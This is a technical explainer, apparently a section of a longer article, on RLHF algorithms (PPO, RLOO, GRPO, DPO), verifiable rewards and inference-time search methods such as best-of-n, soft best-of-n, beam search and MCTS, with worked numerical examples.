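*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, points out that supervised fine-tuning fits the same pattern, except that people supply the answers and every answer has a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning uses the policy's own answers and lets the weight vary with the score, so training can also push the policy away from bad answers. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), models trained only with supervised fine-tuning usually do worse than models that also go through reinforcement learning, partly because sampling lets the policy find good answers that are missing from the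 written examples.

### Why the gradient stops at the text

The policy gradient uses only the reward model's score for each answer. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models as judges, notes that the derivation assumes the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The reward model is a neural network, so its gradients could also show how to improve an answer, but fine-tuning on text normally doesn't use them.

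Sampling makes it hard to fine-tune the language model by following the gradient of the reward model's score. Suppose a small change to a parameter raises the probability that the reply starts with "Thank" from 30% to 30.1%. The software almost always draws the same token as before, so the text and its score stay the same. Occasionally it draws a different token, and the score jumps. Because the score is flat except for these jumps, it has no useful gradient. Rafailov and colleagues give this discreteness as the reason that developers usually use reinforcement learning.

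LeCun described the process differently on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that developers train a network to predict people's ratings and can then backpropagate gradients through it to fine-tune the system. Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards through a network's layers. Taken literally, his description has the gradient passing from the score through the reward model, then through the answer and into the policy. In RLHF, the software backpropagates through the reward model when training it on ratings, and through the policy when fine-tuning it. But the reward model receives only text from the policy and returns only a score, not a gradient.

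Some of the inefficiency that LeCun attributes to reinforcement learning comes from the discreteness of text. The policy receives a score for each answer but no information about which change would have improved it, so it has to find improvements by trying many answers. Discreteness is also an obstacle to planning by gradients, which is why LeCun proposes to search in a continuous representation.

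His description does fit some image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. Every intermediate image is a set of continuous numbers, so a small change in the model's parameters causes a small change in the final image and in its score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used this to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. They passed the gradient of the score back through the sampling steps to a small set of added parameters.

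On one task, the reward was a network's rating, from 1 to 10, of how good an image looks, and the 45 prompts were names of common animals. Backpropagation raised the score more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Backpropagating through only the last sampling step gave the best score for the computation used. Going through all 50 steps was unnecessary and even harmful, since the gradient could grow out of control.

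The factor of 200 is how much faster the score rises, measured for one reward against one rival method. In the same experiment, the images improved at first and then became near-copies of a single high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues also used reward models trained on people's choices between images, and one of these made the generator's pictures more colourful but less photorealistic. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, also reports that backpropagation methods train faster and often give better final results.

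Backpropagation also requires a differentiable reward. A reward model is differentiable, but a physics simulation or a program that checks an answer usually isn't. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that developers would then have to train a differentiable model to imitate the reward, even when the original reward is accurate.

Researchers can make text continuous too, by feeding the model a weighted mixture of several tokens instead of choosing one. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) does this while a model reasons, adding random noise to the weights so that repeated attempts differ, but still trains the model with a policy-gradient method. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) also uses continuous tokens and likewise treats the rewards as constants, sending no gradient through them. Using the reward model's gradient here would raise another difficulty,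 because people have rated only ordinary text and the reward model's scores for mixtures of tokens may be unreliable.

### PPO and the value network

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in early RLHF. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and Meta used it for Llama 2, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. PPO extends the basic policy gradient method with a value network and a limit on the size of each update.

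The value network estimates the value function, which is the average score that an unfinished answer will eventually get. In the dinner example, a perfect value network would predict 0.7, the average over the four replies, before the first token. Only the mistaken reply begins with "Lovely", so once the policy has written that word, the prediction falls to −3.0. The difference, −3.7, is the advantage of that token. The rest of the reply, "see you on Friday!", doesn't change the prediction, so its tokens get an advantage of zero. Without a value network, every token of the reply would get the same advantage.

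Real value networks are less precise. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so the value network has to be trained to estimate from those scores how promising each earlier point was. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this makes it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every token.

The limit on updates exists because PPO can train on the same batch of answers several times. After the first update, the policy that produced the answers is already out of date. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. The quantity to maximise for each token is

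min [ ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ],

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the token gets no further push from this batch once its probability has risen by 20%. If the advantage is negative, the push stops once the probability has fallen by 20%.

Clipping limits how much the policy can change on one batch, but many small updates in the same direction can still take it far from where it started. The KL penalty limits this total change because it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

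### RLOO and GRPO

The value network takes a lot of memory and computation because it is typically about as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and has to keep learning throughout training. RLOO and GRPO do without a value network by sampling several answers to each prompt and using their scores as the baseline.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the average of the other answers' scores as each answer's baseline, as in the example of the four replies. *Back to Basics* (2024) compares this average to a value function without parameters, estimated anew at each training step. Because the baseline leaves out the answer's own score, the gradient estimate is correct on average.

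GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath*. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

For the four dinner replies, the mean score is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the warm reply gets an advantage of 1.63, each curt reply gets −0.82 and the stiff reply gets zero. Including an answer's own score in the mean makes little difference, because it only multiplies all the RLOO advantages by the same factor, here three quarters.

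Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it puts prompts with widely spread scores and prompts with tightly bunched scores on the same scale. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 10. This helps when small differences in score reflect real differences in quality, but they are often noise. RLOO would give the same two answers advantages of −0.01 and +0.01, so it learns slowly when the reward model scores all the policy's answers about the same, even if the reward model ranks them well.

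GRPO uses PPO's clipping but applies the KL penalty differently. PPO's users commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. For each token, GRPO computes q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The penalty is 0.19 if the policy has doubled a token's probability (q = 0.5) and 0.31 if it has halved it (q = 2). It is never negative, and its average over tokens sampled from the policy is the KL divergence. Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers RLOO and GRPO closely related and says that in practice they differ mainly in how they apply this penalty and whether they clip.

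A full PPO setup contains four networks.

| Network | What it does | Does this stage change it? | Which algorithms use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | All three |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | All three, if they use the penalty |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Usually not | All three, unless a program does the scoring |
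| Value network | Predicts the final score of an unfinished answer | Yes | PPO only |

If all four networks had 8 billion parameters each, PPO would hold 32 billion parameters in memory and train 16 billion of them, while GRPO and RLOO would hold 24 billion and train 8 billion. GRPO and RLOO would reduce memory use by more than a quarter, because the network they omit is one that PPO trains, and training a network takes much more memory than running it. But they need several answers to every prompt.

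DeepSeek tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 64 answers to each question. The training questions came from about 144,000 mathematics problems, a learned reward model scored the answers, and β was 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which is harder. The policy also improved on the other benchmarks. These results show that reinforcement learning can work well without a value network, but they only compare the model with itself before training, so they don't show that GRPO beats PPO. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so the ratio was still 1 at each update and the clipping had no effect.

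*DeepSeekMath* also describes two variations. In the first, a reward model scores each step of a solution, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Without needing a value network, this assigns credit more precisely than a single final score, but the reward model must be able to judge unfinished work. In the second, DeepSeek periodically retrained the reward model on answers from the latest policy, mixed with 10% of the older data, because the old reward model might no longer suit the new answers. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy each time, so the KL penalty restarted from zero and the total distance from the original model could keep growing.

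### The ideal policy

Every algorithm so far moves the policy step by step. There is also an exact formula for the policy that maximises the objective. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y | x) × { r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] }.

The score r equals β ln e^(r/β), so both terms in the braces can go into one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y | x) × ln { π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)] }

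The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum, and divide by it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

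Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Probability × e^score | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.274 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.373 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.983 | 1.000 |

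The mean score rises from 0.40 to 1.02. The ideal policy lies 0.34 nats from the reference model, so the objective rises from 0.40 to 1.02 − 0.34, or 0.68, which is also the logarithm of 1.983. Always giving answer C would score 2.0, but that policy lies 2.30 nats from the reference model, so the objective would be −0.30. Answer A, the worst of the three, still has a probability of 35% because it is so likely under the reference model that removing it entirely would increase the distance from that model by more than it would raise the mean score.

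A smaller β makes the scores count for more.

| β | A | B | C | Mean score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.62 | 1.21 |

Going from the reference model to β = 2 adds 0.27 points and 0.07 nats. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.60 points but also 0.88 nats, so the gain per nat is smaller.

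Two properties of the formula matter for comparing fine-tuning with planning. First, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the ideal policy unchanged, because it multiplies every term and Z(x) by the same factor. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model therefore has no effect on the ideal policy. Second, the formula only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. At β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million must score nearly 14 points higher than an answer that starts near certainty to become equally likely.

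Developers can't apply the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 texts of 50 tokens. PPO, RLOO and GRPO train the model on sampled answers to bring it closer to the ideal policy, but the result may still be far from it.

### DPO: fine-tuning without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the formula in reverse. If a reward function determines an ideal policy, then a policy must also imply the reward function for which it would be ideal. Solving the formula for the score gives

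r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining expression into the usual loss for a pair of answers:

loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

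This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Developers can train the policy directly on the raters' choices, using only the policy and the reference model, without a separate reward model, a value network or any sampling during training.

The three answers show that the two routes agree. The ideal policy is 3.73 times as likely as the reference model to give C, and about half as likely to give A. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.32 and −0.68, which differ by exactly 2, the original gap between the two scores. Before training, both ratios are 1, so DPO predicts that raters will choose C over A half the time. A two-point gap implies that raters choose C in 88% of comparisons. If they do, training on enough comparisons moves the policy towards the same ideal as reinforcement learning.

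Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The effect is strongest when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In their experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

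The equivalence holds only for ideal policies, and the two methods can behave differently in practice. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while a reward model can score new answers as the policy changes, including answers to prompts that nobody has rated. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe DPO as stable and light on computation but unable to adapt as the policy's behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that a separate reward model can be better when ratings are scarce or the assumptions about how people choose are wrong. They favour DPO when the policy is flexible enough to represent people's preferences well.

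DPO and RLHF also differ when every rater prefers C to A. The Bradley-Terry loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. In DPO, that gap is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so continued training can drive A's probability towards zero whatever the value of β. In RLHF, developers fix the reward model's scores before the policy starts to learn from them, and β then limits how far the policy moves.

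Skipping the reward model also affects planning, because a developer who wants to choose the best of several answers then needs another way to score them. The ratio of the fine-tuned policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's can serve as the score, since DPO trains this ratio, but computing it requires running both networks on every candidate.

### Learned rewards and checkable rewards

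Reinforcement learning for language models no longer depends on human ratings in some domains. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution and return 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. In coding, it can run tests. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Liu and colleagues cite GRPO as a prominent example of an RLVR algorithm, used in systems such as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

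Policy-gradient algorithms work with either a learned reward model or a verifier because they need only a numerical reward. GRPO, for example, used a learned reward model in the original DeepSeekMath experiments, but uses a verifier in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as requiring no estimated reward model, but that is true only when the reward comes from another source, such as a verifier.

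*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can work without several of the usual parts of RLHF. Its mathematics stage uses a variant of GRPO with correctness as the only reward, so it needs no reward model or value network. The researchers also left out the KL penalty to encourage exploration. The training skips groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect, since their advantages would be zero. Such groups are common. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, eight attempts will all be correct in 43% of cases, and if it solves the problem 1% of the time, all eight will fail in 92% of cases.

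Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning projects turn them off. One likely reason is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers people rated, while a correct sum stays correct however unusual the text around it. But a verifier that checks only the final answer still gives full marks to a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

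Human preferences still matter where no program can check the output, such as when judging whether the warm dinner reply is better than the stiff one. Liu and colleagues regard RLVR as a complement to RLHF because verifiable rewards don't directly capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style. Pan and colleagues say RLHF works for broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness but is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning, where an answer can read well and still be wrong. A program can check an answer such as 17 × 24 = 408 without human raters.

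Language models increasingly provide the judgements, even for subjective qualities. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost, but add that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. Pan and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour their own outputs and that the order of the answers can affect their judgements. Developers can also combine several kinds of reward, as Gu and colleagues did in TIGER.

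A checkable reward is sometimes available for fine-tuning but not for planning. A program can score answers to training problems by comparing them with known solutions, and *REAL* describes this kind of reward as common in training. When a user asks a new question, there is usually no known solution, so planning can use a verifier only if it works without an answer key, as a proof checker or a set of software tests does. Otherwise the search has to rely on a learned scorer, even if the policy was trained with exact checks.

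## Searching for a high-scoring answer at inference time

Planning takes place at inference, when a trained model answers users' prompts. The simplest search, best-of-n, compares finished answers. More complex searches score answers while the model is still writing them.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n samples n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. The answers don't depend on one another, so a developer with enough hardware can generate them all at once. The user still has to wait until every answer is finished and scored.

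Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer y when no two answers have the same score. Let F be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

P(best-of-n returns y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that all n samples score no higher than y. The second removes the cases in which all of them score lower, because then y isn't among the samples.

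### The KL formula and its limits

Researchers usually calculate how far best-of-n moves the answers from the reference model with the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL formula can be derived by giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n samples has rank u with density n × u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at that rank by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n answers, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

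This derivation treats the ranks as continuous, which assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice and that no two answers tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Ties also make the formula too high. If the reward model gave every answer the same score, best-of-n would change nothing, but the formula would still give 0.64 nats for n = 4.

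The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable, as is usually the case for long texts. Beirami and colleagues prove a bound that puts the error at n = 16 below 0.0005 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million. For short factual answers, the formula can give a KL considerably above the true value, so plots of reward against KL make best-of-n look worse than it is.

### Why the gains shrink

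The expected gain in score depends on how widely the scores vary. The table gives this gain in standard deviations above the reference model's mean, assuming that scores are normally distributed.

| n | KL formula, in nats | Expected best score | Ideal policy at the same KL | Maximum win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 98% |

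Going from 1 sample to 4 adds about one standard deviation, but the 48 extra samples between 16 and 64 add less than 0.6. The distance from the reference model also grows slowly, with the logarithm of n. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to move 10 nats from the reference model.

The fourth column gives the gain of the ideal policy from the previous section, which is the target of fine-tuning. Multiplying a normal distribution of scores by e^(score/β) shifts its mean without changing its spread. A shift of d standard deviations gives a KL divergence of d²/2 nats, so the ideal gain is √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of this gain at all three sizes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which gains from both best-of-n and reinforcement learning grew with the square root of the KL divergence.

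The last column shows how often the best of n answers can beat a fresh answer from the reference model, as judged by the reward model. The fresh answer is one more sample, so it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best. The win rate of best-of-n is therefore at most n/(n + 1), a limit that Beirami and colleagues also prove. All these figures describe the reward model's scores rather than the quality of the answers.

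### Best-of-4 on the three answers

In the previous section's example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With n = 4, best-of-n returns A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.240. It returns C if at least one sample is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.344. Otherwise it returns B, with a probability of 0.416.

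| Distribution | A | B | C | Mean score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.240 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Ideal policy, β = 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.272 | 0.414 | 1.10 | 0.42 |

The ideal policy with β = 0.9 has the same mean score as best-of-4, but its KL divergence from the reference model is slightly lower, at 0.42 nats instead of 0.47. The KL formula overestimates the divergence for best-of-4, at 0.64 nats, because four samples from only three possible answers always contain repeats.

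Best-of-4 also returns B more often than C, while the ideal policy returns C more often. They differ because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If C scored 20 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return it 34% of the time, but the ideal policy would return it almost always. Ignoring the size of the gaps between scores helps when the reward model ranks answers well but exaggerates the differences between them, and hurts when a large gap reflects a real difference in quality.

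### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one control, the number of samples. Soft best-of-n adds a second, β, by choosing among the n candidates at random with probabilities proportional to e^(score/β). If the four samples are A, A, B and C and β is 1, the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Soft best-of-n then returns C 61% of the time, B 22% and one of the As 17%.

As β approaches zero, the method always picks the highest-scoring candidate and becomes ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, all the candidates are about equally likely to be picked, which is equivalent to taking a single sample from the reference model. Between these extremes, soft best-of-n approaches the ideal policy for the same β as n grows, because a larger set of candidates better represents the reference model's distribution, and the method reweights the candidates in the same way that the ideal policy reweights the full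 distribution.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the ideal policy and soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the three answers with β = 1, the theorem bounds the divergence at 0.21 nats with 4 samples, 0.06 with 16 and 0.015 with 64. The actual divergence with 4 samples is about 0.05 nats.

With 4 samples, soft best-of-n returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.484, 0.282 and 0.233, for a mean score of 0.75 at a distance of 0.12 nats. This is lower than the 1.02 that the ideal policy reaches with β = 1, mainly because soft best-of-n moves less than the chosen β would suggest. Its score is almost exactly what an ideal policy with a larger β, about 1.6, would achieve at the same distance.

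Soft best-of-n needs many more samples when β is small, because the ideal policy then returns the best answer nearly every time, and soft best-of-n can return that answer only if it is among the candidates. For scores between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats with 16 samples if β is at least 0.5. With 64 samples, the same bound holds for β down to about 0.31.

The random choice in soft best-of-n can also protect against errors in the reward model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found in theory and in experiments that it reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. A poor reward model may give the highest score to a candidate by mistake, and soft best-of-n sometimes chooses a different one.

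### Why long answers need scores along the way

Sampling whole answers becomes inefficient as they get longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows this with a simplified model in which an answer consists of independent parts and its score is the average of the parts' scores.

Suppose each part of an answer has a 50% chance of being good, and the developer wants answers in which 75% of the parts are good. With 20 parts, about one answer in 48 is good enough. With 100 parts, about one in 3.5 million is. But if the software can score each part as the model writes it, two attempts per part are enough, because the chance that at least one of them is good is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. This takes the same amount of text as writing two whole answers, however long the answers are.

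The number of samples needed to find a whole answer that is good throughout grows exponentially with length, because good and bad parts tend to average out. The effect is weaker in real text, since its parts depend on one another and people don't judge an answer by averaging its sentences. Scoring parts takes extra computation, because the scorer has to run many times during each answer.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

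A reward model trained on whole answers is unreliable for scoring partial ones. Given only "Thank you for asking!" as a reply to the dinner invitation, it may return a low score because the text neither accepts nor declines, even though the best reply begins with those words. The search needs an estimate of how good the finished answer is likely to be, rather than a score for the fragment as it stands.

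A value function predicts this. If a version of the assistant follows "Thank you for asking!" with a polite refusal worth 2.0 points three times out of four, and otherwise with an acceptance worth −3.0 points, the value of the opening is 0.75 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 3.0, or 0.75 points.

PPO also trains a value function, but it has to keep up with a policy that changes during training. In a search, the reference model stays fixed, so the right predictions stay fixed too. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, describe two ways to learn them:

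- In the method they call CD-FUDGE, the reference model writes complete answers and the reward model scores them. Developers then train a network to predict the final score from every earlier point in the answer. The network sees "Thank you for asking!" followed by a score of 2.0 in some examples and −3.0 in others, and the squared-error loss pulls its prediction towards the average.
- In CD-Q, the target at each point is the average of the network's own predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Only the final token uses the reward model's score. This method can learn from answers that another model wrote, but the reference model has to supply its probabilities during training.

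For reasoning problems, developers often use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Pan and colleagues contrast this with an outcome reward, which stays at zero until the answer is complete. Process reward models for mathematics usually learn from correctness labels, so they are verifiers rather than models of human preference. They can catch a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right answer, but they are expensive to train. Wei and colleagues note that human labels for individual steps are costly and that automatic labelling works only in narrow domains such as mathematics. One automatic method runs a tree search on problems with known answers and uses the results to label the steps.

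### Choosing tokens and blocks

With a value function V, the software can adjust the reference model's probability for each possible next token z:

P(z) ∝ π_ref(z | text so far) × e^(V(text so far + z)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. In the original dinner example, the first word determines the whole reply, so the word's value is that reply's score.

| First word | Reference probability | Value | Probability × e^value | New probability, β = 1 |
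|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't | 40% | 0.5 | 0.659 | 19.3% |
| Thank | 30% | 2.0 | 2.217 | 64.7% |
| I | 20% | 1.0 | 0.544 | 15.9% |
| Lovely | 10% | −3.0 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

Here the rule gives the same result as the ideal policy for whole answers, but in general it doesn't, because it uses the average score and ignores the spread of outcomes. For example, an opening that always leads to 1 point and one that leads to 0 or 2 points with equal probability both have a value of 1. The ideal policy with β = 1 gives more weight to the riskier opening, because the average of e⁰ and e², about 4.2, is higher than e¹, about 2.7. Mudgal and colleagues therefore distinguish their objective for individual tokens from the objective for whole answers used in RLHF.

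The value network also has to run at every token. Mudgal and colleagues reduce the number of decisions by working in blocks. The reference model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the value network scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. In their experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, this reached the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. The reply can also start to appear after only one block.

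Distance from the reference model accumulates over the blocks. Choosing among four continuations adds at most 0.64 nats, so ten such choices add at most 6.4. Mudgal and colleagues considered only distances below 10 nats, because above that policies show clear signs of exploiting the reward model's errors.

### One round of beam search

A search that keeps only one block at each step can't return to a discarded alternative if the value network makes a mistake. Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several unfinished answers.

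Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the search keeps two unfinished solutions. The model proposes four opening steps, and a process reward model gives them these invented scores.

| Opening step | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | 0.95 | Kept |
| 17 × 24 = 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 | 0.90 | Kept |
| Add 17 to itself repeatedly | 0.40 | Dropped |
| 17 × 24 = 17 × 25 − 24 | 0.10 | Dropped |

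In the next round, the model writes two continuations for each surviving solution. The first solution might continue with 340 + 68 or, by mistake, 340 + 58, and the second with 480 − 72 or, by mistake, 480 − 62. The process reward model scores all four, and the search keeps the two correct ones, which both lead to 408. With best-of-n, the model would have had to get every step right in a single attempt, whereas beam search removes each error soon after it appears.

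Keeping more solutions protects against an inaccurate score but requires more writing and scoring in every round. Beam search can also fill up with near-copies of a single solution, and then keeping several gives little protection.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a solution after a low score, whereas beam search drops it permanently. MCTS stores the steps it has tried as a tree and records how often it has visited each step and how well the resulting solutions did. In each round, it selects a step, expands the tree from there, evaluates the result and updates the records.

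Suppose the search has completed six rounds on 17 × 24. It has visited the opening 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 three times, with two correct results, and 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 twice, with one correct result. It has visited the faulty opening 17 × 25 − 24 once and got a wrong answer.

**Selection.** A common rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each opening's average result:

average + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of visits to that opening, and c controls how strongly the search favours openings with few visits. With c = 1, the three openings get 1.44, 1.45 and 1.34. The search selects 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 because it has had fewer visits, even though its average is lower.

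**Expansion.** The language model writes a new step, such as 480 − 72, after the selected opening, and the software adds it to the tree.

To evaluate the new step, the model completes the solution and gets 408. A checker then gives the solution 1 point. A value function can instead score the step without completing the solution.

In the update step, the software passes the result back up the tree. The selected opening now has two correct results from three visits, the same record as the opening 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, so the search will treat the two equally in the next round.

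For new problems, which have no answer key, Wei and colleagues list substitutes such as taking a majority vote among solutions, running the code if the answer is a program, and asking a language model to judge.

Some systems store partial solutions in the tree, as in this example. Others store complete solutions, which an ordinary reward model can score, and each branch is a rewrite of the solution above it. The update rule also varies. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the best result for code, where a passed test is reliable evidence, and averaging the results for mathematics, where they vary more.

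MCTS on mathematics typically uses 16 to 128 rounds per problem. Each selection uses the results of earlier rounds, so the search is harder to run in parallel than best-of-n.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-n generates every answer in full, including those that will score poorly. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) reduces this waste by scoring the answers partway through and stopping the weakest. Answers take up more memory as they grow, so the method starts with a large batch and drops candidates as the GPU's memory fills up.

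To test whether early scores predict final ones, the researchers generated 1,000 answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the reward model's scores after 256 tokens with its final scores. They then identified the cut-off that would have stopped as many answers as possible without losing the best one. This cut-off can be found only once the best answer is known, so a real search can discard an answer that scores low early but would have finished with the highest score.

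If 64 candidates would each run to 512 tokens, dropping the lower-scoring half after 128 tokens and half of the rest after 256 reduces the total from 32,768 tokens to 16,384. Scoring fragments with an ordinary reward model is risky for the reasons given above, but this method can tolerate less accurate scores than a search that keeps a single continuation, because the best answer only has to score in the top half each time.

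### Drafting with a small model

Another way to save time is to have a small language model write the candidates. Small models are faster but less accurate, so the search needs a way to make up for the difference. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, do this one reasoning step at a time:

1. The small model writes n versions of the next step.
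2. A process reward model scores each version.
3. The large model calculates how probable it finds each version, and the software adjusts the scores accordingly.
4. Soft best-of-n selects one version.
5. If its adjusted score reaches a threshold, the software adds it to the solution. Otherwise the large model writes n versions of its own, and soft best-of-n selects one of those.

The adjusted score is r + β ln(π_large / π_small), where π_large and π_small are the two models' probabilities for the same step. The added term corrects for the small model writing some steps more or less often than the large model would. The experiments used a setting equivalent to β = 0.05, so a step that is ten times as likely under the large model as under the small one gains 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The large model can calculate the probability of a whole step in a single pass,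 which is much faster than writing the step token by token.

The researchers compared this method with soft best-of-n using only the large model, on five sets of mathematics and science problems. Multiplying their figures for seconds per step and steps per problem gives the time per problem.

| Small and large model | n | Large model only | With drafts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 4 | 5.8 s | 4.6 s | 22% |
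| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 16 | 9.9 s | 8.2 s | 17% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 14 billion parameters | 4 | 20.7 s | 15.0 s | 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 and 14 billion parameters | 16 | 45.1 s | 33.3 s | 26% |

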